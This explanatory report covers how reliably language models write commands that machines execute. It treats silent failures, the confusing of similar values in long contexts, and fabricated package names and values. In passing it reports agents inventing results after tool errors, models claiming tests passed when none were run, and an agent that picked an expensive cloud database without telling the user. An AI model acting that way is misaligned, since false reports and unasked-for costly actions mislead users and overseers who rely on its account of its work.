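# How reliably language models write commands whose errors are costly and hard to detect

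## What makes a command's error costly and hard to detect

A large language model is a program that continues a given text by predicting what comes next, one small piece at a time. In a chat, a person reads the output before acting on it. Increasingly, the output goes instead to a machine as a command, which here means any text that a machine executes to change or read state, such as a shell line (an instruction to an operating system), a database query, a configuration file, a program or an instruction to a device.

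Some wrong commands stop with an error message and change nothing. Others run normally, do the wrong thing, and return the same output as the right command. The damage depends heavily on which of these happens, and a model's overall error rate gives little information about how often each one does.

### From predicted text to executed action

An agent is a language model that works in a loop, proposing actions, having them executed and reading the results. The harness is the software that passes the model's commands to the machine and returns the output. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop in Codex CLI, an OpenAI coding agent that runs on the user's computer.

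The harness assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of tools the model may use, a description of the machine (the current directory, the type of shell) and the user's request. This text becomes a sequence of tokens, integers that each stand for a word or part of a word. The model produces more tokens, which become text again. If the text is a message to the user, the turn ends. If it is a request to use a tool, such as running a shell command, the harness runs the command, appends the output to the prompt and sends the whole prompt to the model again. One turn can include hundreds of these requests.

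When the model writes a command, its only information about the machine is the text in its context. If a command deletes the wrong files and prints nothing, the model receives an empty output and writes its next command based on that.

Someone who asks a chatbot how to delete old files gets a command as text, and can look up an unfamiliar option or try the command on a copy of the files first. An agent can run the command without a person involved. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, describe this as a shift from "suggestion" to "execution" and regard it as the main source of the accidental harms they study.

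People still supervise many agents. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers 998,481 Claude tool calls made through the company's public interface in late 2025 and early 2026. About 73% appeared to have a human in the loop in some way, and 0.8% appeared irreversible. These figures are rough because Claude rated each call with little view of the customers' wider systems.

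People are reviewing fewer of the commands written by Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding agent. Since August 14, 2026, new sessions on several of its plans have started in a mode where an automated classifier reviews actions, instead of a person approving each one. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users had been approving 97% of permission prompts, and that 25% of interactive sessions began with permission checks bypassed. Most of those prompts were probably for safe commands, but such a high approval rate suggests that many people were clicking without reading.

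### Success, clean failure and silent failure

*Look Before You Leap* (Althoubi, 2026) defines terms that can be applied to any kind of command. The target, T, is the effect the command should have, fixed before anything runs, and R is the effect it actually has. For a command that only reads, the effect is the value it returns.

- **Success:** R matches T.
- **Clean failure:** the machine refuses the command, or the command stops with an error, so that someone can retry or repair it.
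- **Silent failure:** the command takes effect, R differs from T, and nothing signals an error.

Published rates of silent failure use different denominators. Suppose that of 1,000 commands, 900 succeed, 80 fail with an error and 20 fail silently. Silent failures are then 2% of all commands, 2.2% of the commands that ran without error, and 20% of all failures. Althoubi uses the second rate, the share of silent failures among commands that a check let through.

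An agent can recover from a clean failure, but it doesn't always do so. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) reports that agents whose tools returned faults recovered correctly in only 19% to 68% of cases. After an error, an agent may loop, drift from its task or invent a result, and a clean failure can lead to a silent one a few steps later.

### An example: deleting old logs

Suppose a server writes one log file a day, and someone asks an agent to delete log files older than 30 days. On Linux the usual tool is `find`, which walks through a directory and evaluates an expression for each thing in it:

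`find /srv/app/logs -type f -mtime +30 -delete`

Here `-type f` matches ordinary files, `-mtime +30` matches files whose contents last changed more than 30 days ago, and `-delete` removes the file. GNU `find` works through these from left to right and stops once the outcome is settled (GNU, 2024). A file last changed ten days ago fails the age test, so `find` never reaches `-delete`.

Suppose the model misspells an option and writes `-mtme +30` instead of `-mtime +30`. `find` does not recognise the option and stops with the message "invalid predicate", which GNU lists in *Error Messages From find*. This failure is clean because no files are deleted and the agent can read the message and correct the spelling.

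Suppose instead that the model writes `+3` for `+30`. The command is still valid. According to GNU, the tool rounds ages down to whole 24-hour periods, so `+3` matches files that are at least four days old. If there is one log per day, the command deletes 27 logs that should have been kept.

The third error is one of order:

`find /srv/app/logs -delete -type f -mtime +30`

No test comes before `-delete`, so `find` applies it to everything, including the subdirectories and the log directory itself. The age test runs only on files that are already gone. GNU warns about this in the entry for `-delete`. (If `-delete` comes after `-type f` but before the age test, the directories survive and every ordinary file goes.)

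The correct command, the `+3` command and the command with the misplaced `-delete` all print nothing, because `-delete` turns off the default printing of file names. All three also return an exit status of zero, the code for success, as long as every removal succeeds. The harness therefore appends the same empty output in each case, and the agent has nothing in its context to tell them apart.

A warning from the tool would be of limited use. By default, `find` issues most warnings only when its input is a terminal (GNU, *Warning Messages*), which is often not the case when software runs the command. In *Docs for find -delete out of sync*, Youngman (2022), one of the tool's maintainers, considered adding a warning for a misplaced `-delete` and pointed out that the files would still be gone. Nothing seems to have changed since, as the release notes for the July 2026 version (reproduced in Dubbs,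 *findutils-4.11.0*) mention no change to the order of evaluation or the rounding of ages.

Because of the rounding, even the "correct" command may not do quite what the user meant. A file aged 30 days and 12 hours counts as 30, which is not greater than 30, so `+30` leaves it in place. A user who meant the request literally needed `+29`. The difference would hardly matter for old logs, but it could matter under a legal limit on keeping personal data. Althoubi can fix the target in advance because the benchmark's builder chooses it. In ordinary use, the target is whatever the person meant, and the request may not make that clear.

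### Likelihood, detection and cost

The log example shows that how likely an error is, how likely anyone is to notice it, and how much damage it does are separate. A misspelt option might be the most frequent of the three errors, but it wastes only seconds. The misplaced `-delete` destroys the most, but people will probably find out soon, because the service fails the next time it tries to open a file in a directory that no longer exists. The `+3` error destroys less and can stay hidden until somebody investigating a fault wants a log from two weeks ago.

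Whether a program reports an error depends largely on the form of the command. The `find` program checks option names against a fixed list, so it rejects most misspelled ones. But it accepts any number of days as a file's age, so it reports no error if the command has 3 days instead of 30.

Althoubi measured this effect in source code, using 640 edits to 224 Python files. Each edit had a fixed intended result and was written in several formats. Althoubi then altered the files, for instance by shifting the text one line, as happens when a file changes after an agent reads it but before the agent edits it. After a one-line shift, edits addressed by line number silently corrupted 99.1% of files. Edits that quoted the exact code to be replaced were never silently applied in the wrong place, because they failed cleanly when the quoted code no longer matched. No language model wrote these edits,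 so the 99.1% figure shows how often a stale line number silently corrupts a file but doesn't measure how often models produce one.

Errors also take time to notice, and an agent running in a loop keeps acting in the meantime. *Failure as a Process* (2026) traces one run in which a command to change directory failed at step 2 without output. The agent took the empty result for success and built a website in the wrong place. The first visible error came at step 23, from an unrelated command. If no visible error appears, detection may depend on someone looking at the finished product. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) records eight weeks of failures in one working agent system, where this was the best way to detect them. Thousands of automated tests had prevented none of the new kinds of incident.

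Researchers have mostly used severity scales to measure the harm an error causes. Anthropic's scale runs from 0, a fully reversible action confined to the local workspace, to 10, irreversible harm to a whole company. Deleting rows from a live database is an example of a 7. Al Hasan and Biswas graded 547 incidents reported by users of coding tools on a five-point scale, where the middle grade covers "silent degradation". That grade combines how visible a failure is with how much damage it does, which makes the two hard to separate. Their sample also contains only failures that somebody noticed and reported, so it cannot show how many went unnoticed.

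### Expected loss per command

The three properties combine into an expected loss, the average cost of letting a model write and run a command of a given type. In words, it is the probability of an error, times the sum of two products: the chance that the error goes unnoticed times its cost if unnoticed, and the chance that someone notices it times the cost of repair. In symbols:

L = p × [u × C_u + (1 − u) × C_r]

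Here p is the probability of an error, u the chance that an error goes unnoticed, C_u the cost of an unnoticed error, and C_r the cost of repairing a noticed one. "Someone" can be a person, a program or the agent itself. When one command can go wrong in several ways, each way has its own values and loss, and the total loss is their sum.

The table applies the formula to the log example. The inputs are invented to show the arithmetic, with costs in minutes of work.

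| Error | p | u | C_u | C_r | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misspelt option | 1 in 100 | 0 | – | 1 | 0.01 |
| `+3` for `+30` | 1 in 1,000 | 0.9 | 3,000 | 60 | 2.71 |
| `-delete` placed first | 1 in 10,000 | 0.2 | 6,000 | 600 | 0.17 |

On these figures, misspellings make up 90% of the errors but only about 0.3% of the loss. A model that never misspelt an option would therefore make 90% fewer errors but leave its users almost as badly off as before. Different inputs would change these shares, but a benchmark that counts every wrong command equally cannot show how much loss the errors cause.

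The repair cost depends on whether anyone can undo the action. Claude Code saves a copy of a file before editing it, but Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* says the tool has no such copies for databases, deployments and other remote systems. People can't undo an error they don't know about, so the low share of irreversible actions in Anthropic's data is reassuring about C_r but much less so about C_u.

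The formula covers only one command, but small losses add up over thousands of them. It also leaves out the harm done by refusing good commands, so a check that refused every command would reduce L to zero despite being useless.

### Hard cases

A wrong command sometimes does no harm. If the agent runs the `+3` command in a directory where every log is more than 30 days old, the command deletes exactly the files it should, so R matches T and the outcome is a success. The same command would do damage in another directory, so a test that runs each command on a single arrangement of files will miss some wrong commands. If the command instead deletes 27 recent logs that nobody ever needed, the outcome is a silent failure with a cost close to zero.

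**A correct command can cause an error when it runs twice.** Running the log deletion again does no harm, because the second run finds nothing left to delete. But a command that transfers money or adds a line to a configuration file may succeed the first time and fail silently the second, even though the command is identical. The outcome depends on both the command and the state of the system when it runs. Agents can repeat commands because a harness usually sets a time limit. If a command changes something and then exceeds the limit, the agent sees an error and tries again.

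A related case is a deletion that removes half the files and then fails on the rest with a permission error. The error message makes the failure visible, but a retry won't restore the deleted files. In the formula, this is a noticed error with a high repair cost.

An agent queries a database for the number of customers lost in a quarter, and the query counts some of them twice. The wrong figure goes into a report, and nobody notices until a year later. The query changed nothing in the database, but it was a silent failure from the moment it ran because it returned a wrong value without an error message.

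Sometimes the command is correct and the error comes from the service that receives it. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) gives the example of a catalogue that returns a well-formed reply with a success status code but the wrong count. In tests with such faults, unguarded agents gave wrong answers 74.0% of the time. The user is still misled, but these cases should not count in measuring how well models write commands.

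The late discovery is a problem for the formula, which treats an error as either noticed or unnoticed. A workable cut-off is whether someone notices the error before anyone relies on the result. Where the cost grows steadily with time, replacing the bracket with the average of C(D), the cost of an error discovered after a delay D, is more accurate. One developer in Al Hasan and Biswas's collection asked an agent to set up cloud storage for a small development dataset. The agent chose a database at $375 a month without warning the developer, who found out six months later from a bill for $2,400, when about $30 would have been enough.

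## How models confuse details within a long context

A model confuses details when its context contains the right value but it writes a different one. Suppose an agent has read a file that names two databases, `db-staging` for testing and `db-prod` for live customers. The user asks for a backup of the live database, and the agent writes a command that backs up `db-staging`. The command runs, produces a backup file and returns no error.

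Two other kinds of error can look the same to the user. In fabrication, the model writes a name that appears nowhere in its context, such as `db-production-01`. In the other kind, the right value was once in the context but no longer is. This can happen when a long session exceeds the model's context window, the maximum number of tokens it can take in. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes the usual remedy, compaction, in which the model summarises its earlier work. If the summary leaves out the live database's name, the model can no longer look it up in its context.

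A log of the exact text that the harness sent to the model is usually enough to tell these errors apart. If the log contains both the right value and the wrong one the model wrote, the model confused them. If it contains only the wrong value, the right one was cut off or the agent never read it. If the wrong value appears nowhere in the log, the model made it up.

When a summary keeps an old port number and drops the new one, even a model that read its context perfectly would put the old port in its command. The error looks like confusion but needs a different fix. The agent has to read the file again, because the new number is no longer in its context.

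### How attention is shared

Language models rely on attention, a calculation that sets how much each earlier token contributes to the next one. The model gives every token in the context a score, which is high if the token seems relevant at that point. A function called softmax then turns the scores into shares that add up to one. Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, writes the share of the evidence, meaning the passage that holds the right answer, as:

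a* = e^(s*) / (e^(s*) + Σ e^(s_j))

Here s* is the score of the evidence, and the sum runs over the scores s_j of everything else in the context.

Because the scores are exponents, small differences between them can greatly change how much attention each token gets. Suppose the evidence is one token with a score of 10, among 1,000 other tokens that each have a score of 0. Since e^10 is about 22,026 and e^0 is 1, the evidence gets 22,026 / 23,026 of the attention, or about 0.96.

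A rival statement is text that gives the wanted item a different value or closely resembles the right passage. If the context also contains three rivals, each with a score of 9, the evidence's share of attention falls to 22,026 / 47,336, or about 0.47. Each rival adds about 8,103 to the denominator, as much as 8,103 of the irrelevant tokens add together.

Length also lowers the share in this formula. With no rivals, 32,000 tokens at score 0 would reduce it to about 0.41. Whether long irrelevant text does harm in practice depends on how low real models score it, which researchers have to measure.

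Models run this calculation many times in parallel, in units called attention heads, and over many layers, so a share of 0.47 does not mean a 47% chance of a right answer. In one small model, Liu found almost no loss until the share in the heads that best located the evidence fell to about 0.35. Below that, the loss rose steeply.

### Length or competition

Researchers agree that models often do worse on long inputs, but they disagree about why. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) inserted irrelevant text between the facts and the question in short problems. They also had the models recite each problem word for word, to check that they could still find it. When essays were used to lengthen the inputs to 30,000 tokens, Llama-3.1-8B recited 970 of 1,000 problems from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, without a mistake. Its accuracy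 on those problems was still 24.2% lower than on the short versions.

Essays might distract a model, so Du and colleagues replaced them with blank space. They then masked the filler, blocking all attention to it but leaving the facts and the question as far apart as before. With 30,000 masked tokens, Llama lost 21.1 points on MMLU and 50 points on HumanEval, a set of programming tasks. The smallest loss for either Llama or Mistral-7B, the other model in this test, was 7.9 points. Du and colleagues concluded that length does harm even when nothing distracts the model.

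Liu disputes this for retrieval, the task of finding one item in a long text. Liu tested five open models that are very small by current standards, with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Each context contained one sentence such as "The secret code of the river is 4821", and the model had to complete a sentence with the river's code. Liu kept the context length and the position of this sentence fixed and varied the surrounding text. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-1.5B.

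| Text around the evidence | Context length | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral text (random words, numbers or one repeated sentence) | 32K tokens | 0.96 to 0.99 |
| The same neutral text, masked | 32K tokens | 0.48 to 0.54 |
| Sentences in the same form, some about the same river | 8K to 32K tokens | 0.11 to 0.21 |

If length were the cause, the visible neutral text should have done as much harm as the masked text. Liu attributes the difference to masking itself. Models track order by giving each token a position number, and masking hides the filler without renumbering the remaining tokens. This leaves a gap of thousands of positions, which did not occur in training.

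Blank space also seems to be a poor control. Adding 4,096 tokens of blank space to MMLU questions cut Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy from 59.1% to 36.0%, while adding the same amount of neutral text cut it only to 57.5%.

In Liu's retrieval task, scores fell almost entirely because of sentences that gave the same river a different code. In contexts of up to 2,048 tokens, the five models scored 0.97 to 1.00 without such a sentence and 0.25 to 0.52 with at least one. Over 126,473 trials, the share of attention on the evidence explained 35% to 58% of the variation in loss, depending on the model, while context length explained 2% to 8%. Liu did not alter attention directly, so the link between attention and loss is a correlation.

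These results don't clearly show confusion. If one sentence gives the river's code as 4821 and another gives it as 7730, nothing in the text marks either as correct, and a careful human would have to guess too. Guessing among a few candidates would produce roughly the same accuracy, between a quarter and a half. The experiment is good evidence that neutral text does little harm to small models in a simple retrieval task, but weaker evidence about whether a model can choose correctly when the context settles which value is right.

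Liu's criticism also doesn't undermine one of Du and colleagues' results, because the filler in that test was essays in ordinary, visible text. The model saw the values of 50 variables and had to add three of them. With about 7,000 tokens of essays between the values and the question, Llama's accuracy fell by 59% from a baseline of 96%, while its ability to recite the problem fell by only 8%. The task required the model to calculate with the values as well as find them, and Liu accepts that length may matter for reasoning.

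The two findings are therefore mostly compatible. Irrelevant text seems to do little harm when a model only has to copy one value, and more when it has to work something out. Writing a backup command may only require copying a server's address, but deleting records older than a retention period stated an hour earlier also requires calculating a cutoff date.

The larger models that Du and colleagues tested were more robust. With 30,000 tokens of blank space, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 and a Claude model lost at most 7 points on any of four tasks, except that the Claude model lost 67.6 points on MMLU. Given Liu's result with blank space, that drop may have been due more to the filler than to length.

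### A few similar passages do most of the damage

Gao, Chen and Huang (2026), in *The First Drop of Ink*, used questions with definite answers and avoided the problem of contradictory evidence. They kept the context at a fixed length and varied the share of "hard" filler, meaning Wikipedia passages on the question's subject that did not contain the answer. The rest of the filler was either a repeated sentence or unrelated passages.

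The first few hard passages did most of the harm. In a test with 128K tokens of context, where the rest of the filler was the repeated sentence, 58% of Qwen2.5-7B's total loss on one set of questions had occurred by the time 10% of the filler was hard. If every hard passage had done equal harm, the figure would have been 10%.

The attention formula explains this pattern. In Llama-3.1-8B, Gao and colleagues found that tokens in hard passages scored on average 5.83 higher than tokens in the repeated sentence. Since e^5.83 is about 340, each hard token received about 340 times as much attention as a token in the repeated sentence. In a long context, the evidence's share of attention is roughly its original share divided by 1 + p(r − 1), where p is the proportion of the filler that is hard and r is this ratio. With r fixed at 340, making 1% of the filler hard leaves the evidence with 23% of its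 original share, and making 10% hard leaves it with 3%, so adding more hard filler can reduce the share only slightly further.

Removing half of the similar passages should therefore help little, and Gao and colleagues found that to be the case. The formula doesn't explain another of their results. In one series they started with 131K tokens, 80% of them in similar passages, and removed only similar passages. In another they started with 20% in similar passages and removed only unrelated ones. Accuracy improved about equally in both series down to 47K tokens. It differed only near the end, at 27K tokens, when similar passages made up 3% of the context in the first series and 97% in the second.

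In the series that began with 20% hard filler, the amount of hard text never changed. If competition for attention were the only factor, removing unrelated passages should have had almost no effect. It may have had a larger effect because the ratio of 340 applies to a repeated sentence, and unrelated Wikipedia passages may compete more strongly. But the simpler explanation is that length does matter once a context contains similar passages, which supports part of Du and colleagues' argument.

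In *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models*, Ghaffari, Fatehi and colleagues (2026) offer a reason why the risk grows with the number of rivals, even if each one is easy to distinguish from the evidence. They treat the rivals' scores as random draws. The evidence's score has a ceiling, but the highest of N random scores tends to rise as N grows, so eventually a rival outscores the evidence.

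Suppose each rival has a 1 in 1,000 chance of scoring high enough to displace the evidence. With 100 rivals, the chance that none of them does is 90%. With 1,000 it is 37%, and with 5,000 it is below 1%. In general the accuracy A has an upper limit:

A ≤ a₀ + (1 − a₀) × q^N

Here q is the chance that a single rival stays below the threshold, and a₀ is the accuracy the model would still have when it misses the evidence, for instance by guessing. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the evidence's lead must grow in proportion to √(log N) to keep accuracy constant. Going from 100 rivals to 10,000 raises the necessary lead by only about 41%.

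N counts only text that could plausibly compete, so a million tokens of unrelated prose may add little to it. The proof also assumes that the scores are independent, which is doubtful in an agent's session because the same wrong value may appear many times.

The experiments that go with this theory are small, but they show the kind of error it predicts. Ghaffari and colleagues hid a fact and several decoys in passages from a novel and asked GPT-4o for the fact. It answered correctly in all ten trials with 100 surrounding sentences, and in eight of ten at each of 300, 500 and 1,000 sentences. All six wrong answers were decoys, so the model confused details rather than fabricating them.

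A second experiment kept the length at about 20,000 tokens and gave the models 300 records, only one of which answered the question. When the other records were unrelated, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 were always right. When they had the same format but described different people or things, accuracy fell to 88.9% for Claude and 96.7% for GPT-4.1, though only Claude's drop was statistically significant. When the other records were about someone with the same surname, Claude scored 100% and GPT-4.1 scored 98.3%.

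In Liu's experiments, sentences that resembled the evidence only in form had almost no effect. But Liu could test this only in contexts of up to 2,048 tokens, with far fewer such sentences. The extreme-value account would predict the difference, although different models and tasks could also explain it.

### How well current models tell similar items apart

Early tests of long contexts hid a single fact in irrelevant text. They showed that models used facts near the start or end of a context better than those in between, a pattern known as "lost in the middle". RULER, a test suite from 2024, added harder tasks, such as counting how often words occur. These results are now mainly of historical interest. *ATLAS* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a comparison of 26 models, replaced RULER's aggregation tasks because leading models had nearly perfect scores on them.

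Multi-round co-reference resolution (MRCR) is a more demanding test. According to LLM Stats' *OpenAI-MRCR*, the model reads a long artificial conversation in which the same request appears several times, and has to reproduce the response to one particular instance. For example, the conversation might contain eight requests for a poem about rain, and the model might have to reproduce the sixth poem. The model could confuse it with the other seven, but the question has only one right answer, which is in the context.

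Huang and colleagues used the version with eight such items and reported average scores for two ranges of context length, 8K to 128K tokens and 8K to 1M. GPT-5.2 averaged 88.2 over the shorter range and 47.3 over the longer one, while Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 85.0 and 49.7. The average for contexts between 128K and 1M alone can be calculated from these figures.

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, does far better. Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, reports its scores on OpenAI's eight-item test.

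| Model | 8K to 128K tokens | Above 128K tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 88.2 | about 42 (128K to 1M) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.0 | about 45 (128K to 1M) |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | 100 (256K to 512K), 96.3 (512K to 1M) |

The rows aren't strictly comparable, because Huang and colleagues ran the test with their own software and counted only exact matches. They also cut out the middle of any conversation that was too long for a model's context window, so some of the losses in *ATLAS* may come from text that the model never received. Even so, the gap is large enough to show that the strongest models have improved a great deal since *ATLAS* appeared in May 2026.

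Many agents run on smaller, cheaper models, which still do poorly on this task. In *TrajLong*, Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) averaged MRCR scores over versions with two, four and eight items. Qwen3-14B scored 19.2 and GPT-OSS-120B scored 16.7. Peng and colleagues then trained variants of the Qwen model on material from recorded agent sessions, including questions that required picking out one of several similar search results. The best variant scored 21.6, compared with 16.6 for a variant that had only the final stage of training.

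A high MRCR score may be weak evidence that a model handles code well. Across the 26 models in *ATLAS*, the rank correlation between retrieval and code understanding was 0.07 at 128K tokens. Kimi K2.6 scored only 35.6 on retrieval but came sixth on the group of realistic tasks that included code. MRCR prompts also specify which instance to retrieve, whereas an agent asked to "use the new address" has to work out which address is new.

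### Copying long data into a command

Some commands contain data that the model has to copy from its context, such as a list of readings to insert into a database. If the data are long and repetitive, the model can miscopy them even when the context contains no other data it could confuse them with.

In *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models*, Dai and Fan (2026) gave two models a sequence of identical items, such as a long row of the letter "a" separated by commas, to pass unchanged to a tool that recorded it. The models were probably Gemini 3.7 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5, judging by their counting scores elsewhere in the study. The Gemini model copied sequences exactly up to about 420 items. Beyond that, it dropped blocks of items, leaving its copies 50 to 200 items short. The Claude model was exact up to about 448 items, then repeated material, making some copies up to 475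 items too long.

The tool accepted any list it received, so these failures produced no error message. A database would usually accept an incorrect list too. If a sensor reported zero 600 times in a row and the model inserted 500 zeros, every row would be valid, and any later reading in the same list would be matched with the wrong time.

Repetition causes the problem. When items differ, the model can find its place in the original by matching the last thing it wrote, but it can't do this when the items are identical. In a related test, Dai and Fan gave three models tables of distinct words, each paired with a number, and asked for one entry. All three models answered correctly at every table size up to 1,000 entries. This suggests that the limit of a few hundred items applies to repetitive data in particular, though it doesn't show that models can copy varied data of any length, because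 looking up one entry is easier than copying a thousand.

Dai and Fan point out that a tool can avoid the problem by accepting a reference to stored data. The model writes a short file path, such as `/data/readings.csv`, and an ordinary program reads the file and passes on every byte. The model never reproduces the data, so it can't make copying errors in it, however many items there are. It can still confuse similar names and choose the wrong file, but the path is short enough for a person to check.

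### Rivals in an agent's session

As an agent works, its context accumulates details that the model could mistake for the one it needs. The harness resends the whole prompt after each command, so an old value stays in the context after the agent changes it. In recorded agent sessions, Peng and colleagues found searches that returned several passages on the same topic and series of edits that made earlier information about a file outdated.

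Suppose an agent raises a service's time limit from 30 to 300 seconds. It prints the configuration file, makes the edit, and reads yesterday's log. In its context, `timeout=30` now appears in the printed file, in the edit command as the text to replace, and several times in the log. `timeout=300` may appear only once, in the edit command, because a successful edit often prints nothing. Later the user asks for the same setting on a second server. If the agent writes 30 instead of 300, the command is still valid and the server accepts it.

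Unlike the codes in Liu's experiment, these values have a chronological order, so an attentive reader could tell that 300 replaced 30. The model has to use that order, even though most of the matching text in its context supports the old value, 30.

A model may also have to choose between staging and production addresses that are both correct and current. They may differ by only a digit or two, as `10.0.4.17` and `10.0.4.71` do, and they tend to appear beside the same user names and table names. This resembles the most harmful condition in Ghaffari and colleagues' 300-record test, where the records shared a format but described different things. None of these experiments measured how often a model puts the wrong address into a command, but reports of agents that mistook production for a test system show that it happens in practice.

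Shortening the context helps, but Gao and colleagues' results suggest that removing competing details brings little further benefit until almost none are left. Doing staging and production work in separate sessions would make it easier to reach that point than cleaning up a mixed session would. Starting a new session after settings change also leaves the old values behind, provided that the notes carried over contain only the new ones.

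Du and colleagues suggest that the model first recite the relevant facts and then solve the problem from the recitation alone. With about 26,000 tokens of essay filler, this raised Mistral-7B's accuracy on school mathematics problems from 35.5% to 66.7%. But if the model recites the staging address instead of the production address, it can't correct the mistake in the second step, because the production address is missing from the shorter prompt. Ghaffari and colleagues make the same point in their theory, where selecting a few passages helps only if the reduction in confusion is larger than the risk of leaving out the evidence.

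References can help here too. A harness can store the two addresses under the names `STAGING_DB` and `PROD_DB`, so the model writes a name and never sees the addresses. The model still has to pick the right name, but the names clearly distinguish staging from production, and a person or program reading the command can immediately identify which database it will change.

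## Fabricated names, values and reports of work

A model fabricates when it states something that has no basis in its context or in fact. It might write a command to install a package that does not exist, give a customer's balance after the database returned nothing, or tell the user that all tests passed when it never ran them. Researchers often call these errors hallucinations, a broader term for any plausible falsehood from a model.

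Whether anyone notices a fabrication depends largely on what the model invented. A command that contains an invented name usually fails with an error because the machine can't find the name. An invented value, such as an account balance, causes no error because it has the same form as a real one. Users may not notice that a report of work is invented if the report is all they read.

### Why models guess

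*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that models fabricate because their training and evaluations reward guessing over saying "I don't know".

The argument starts with pretraining, the first stage of training, which fits a model to a very large body of text. Kalai and colleagues show that this leads to errors even if every sentence in the text is true. Their proof compares writing a statement with an easier task, judging whether a given statement is valid. Suppose a test contains equal numbers of true statements and random plausible errors. Any language model can take this test if a statement counts as "valid" whenever the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible errors. Then:

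err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the share of the model's own output that is wrong, err_iiv is its error rate on the test ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"), and |V| is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration, or how far the model's probabilities differ from the frequencies in its training text, and pretraining pushes it towards zero. If the last two terms are small and a model mislabels 20% of the test, at least about 40% of what it writes on that subject will be wrong.

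Models rarely misspell words, because spelling follows patterns that they can learn, but they can't work out a birthday they never saw, because birthdays follow no pattern. For facts like these, Kalai and colleagues prove that the error rate after pretraining should be at least roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The reasoning comes from Alan Turing's method of estimating how much remains unseen from the number of things seen once in a sample. Kalai and Vempala proved an earlier version, which left out prompts and "I don't know" answers, in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023).

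Commands contain many such facts, including the names of a company's servers and the options of a program that few people use.

The proof assumes that the training text is true, that the facts are independent of each other, and that the model is well calibrated. False training text would only add errors. Models tend to be well calibrated after pretraining, but later training can change that. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, rejects the idea that hallucinations are inevitable, because a finished model could avoid errors by declining to answer.

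Finished models still guess, according to Kalai and colleagues, because of how developers test them. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model has a 30% chance of guessing an option's name correctly, guessing earns 0.3 points on average, while "I don't know" earns none. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined use this kind of scoring, including SWE-bench, a test of software repairs. A more cautious model therefore looks worse to developers, who choose models and training methods partly by these scores.

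*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) shows the effect in an experiment with 4,326 factual questions. The model generated two responses to each question and gave an answer only if it judged them consistent. For GPT-5, this cut accuracy from 49% to 42%, but the published scores imply that wrong answers fell from about 44% to 14%. Most users would probably prefer the model with this check, although a leaderboard based on accuracy would rank it lower.

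Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty for a wrong answer in the question. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses L points and "I don't know" earns 0, then a guess with probability p of being right has an expected score of p − (1 − p) × L. Guessing therefore scores better on average than "I don't know" only if p is greater than L/(1 + L). With a penalty of 9, the model should answer only if it is more than 90% sure. The appropriate penalty could be far higher for a command that deletes data.

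The main objection is that scoring doesn't seem to explain everything. Kalai and colleagues told four models (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5) how much an "I don't know" was worth, on scales equivalent to penalties of 3 and 9. The models abstained more often as the penalty rose, but all four still scored below zero, which is worse than if they had never answered. Either they could not estimate their chance of being wrong, or they did not use the estimate. Kalai and colleagues could reply that these models had learned under the old scoring, but the experiment did not train any model under the new scoring, so it doesn't show how much a change would help. Kalai and colleagues also acknowledge that users rarely state a penalty in their requests.

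The pretraining argument also leaves some fabrication unexplained. The share of facts seen only once in training text sets only a minimum error rate, and it doesn't account for errors about facts that appear many times. Academic publications are usually mentioned repeatedly, but models are known for inventing references. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does. The same explanation may apply to software packages, because popular ones also appear often, in thousands of tutorials.

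### Invented software packages

A package is reusable code that a programmer can install with one command, such as `pip install` for Python or `npm install` for JavaScript. Invented package names are relatively easy to count because public registries list the packages that exist.

In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) asked each of five models roughly 40,000 programming questions in April 2026 and collected 199,840 answers. Churilov extracted the names of the packages that each answer installed or imported, and checked them in November against the live Python and JavaScript registries. Churilov counted a name as invented if no such package existed when the model wrote it.

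| Model | Invented, as a share of package mentions | Answers with an invented package | Refused or returned no code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63% | 2.34% | 1.27% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09% | 2.75% | 18.77% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77% | 3.39% | 8.11% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80% | 2.66% | 1.97% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02% | 2.15% | 31.51% |

The two rates count the same errors but use different denominators. GPT-5.4-mini has the highest share of invented mentions (5.02%) and the lowest share of affected answers (2.15%), mainly because it gave no usable code for almost a third of the questions. It ran with minimal reasoning to save money, which may also have affected its results.

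Churilov reused the questions of Spracklen and colleagues, who had tested 16 models released in 2023 and 2024. On average, invented packages made up 5.2% of package mentions by the commercial models and 21.7% by the open-source models. GPT-4 Turbo had the lowest rate, 3.59%. By this measure, the 2026 models are about as reliable as the best commercial models of 2024. DeepSeek V3.2, the only one of the five with openly available weights, had a rate in the same range as the others, but Churilov did not test the smaller open models that many people run on their own computers.

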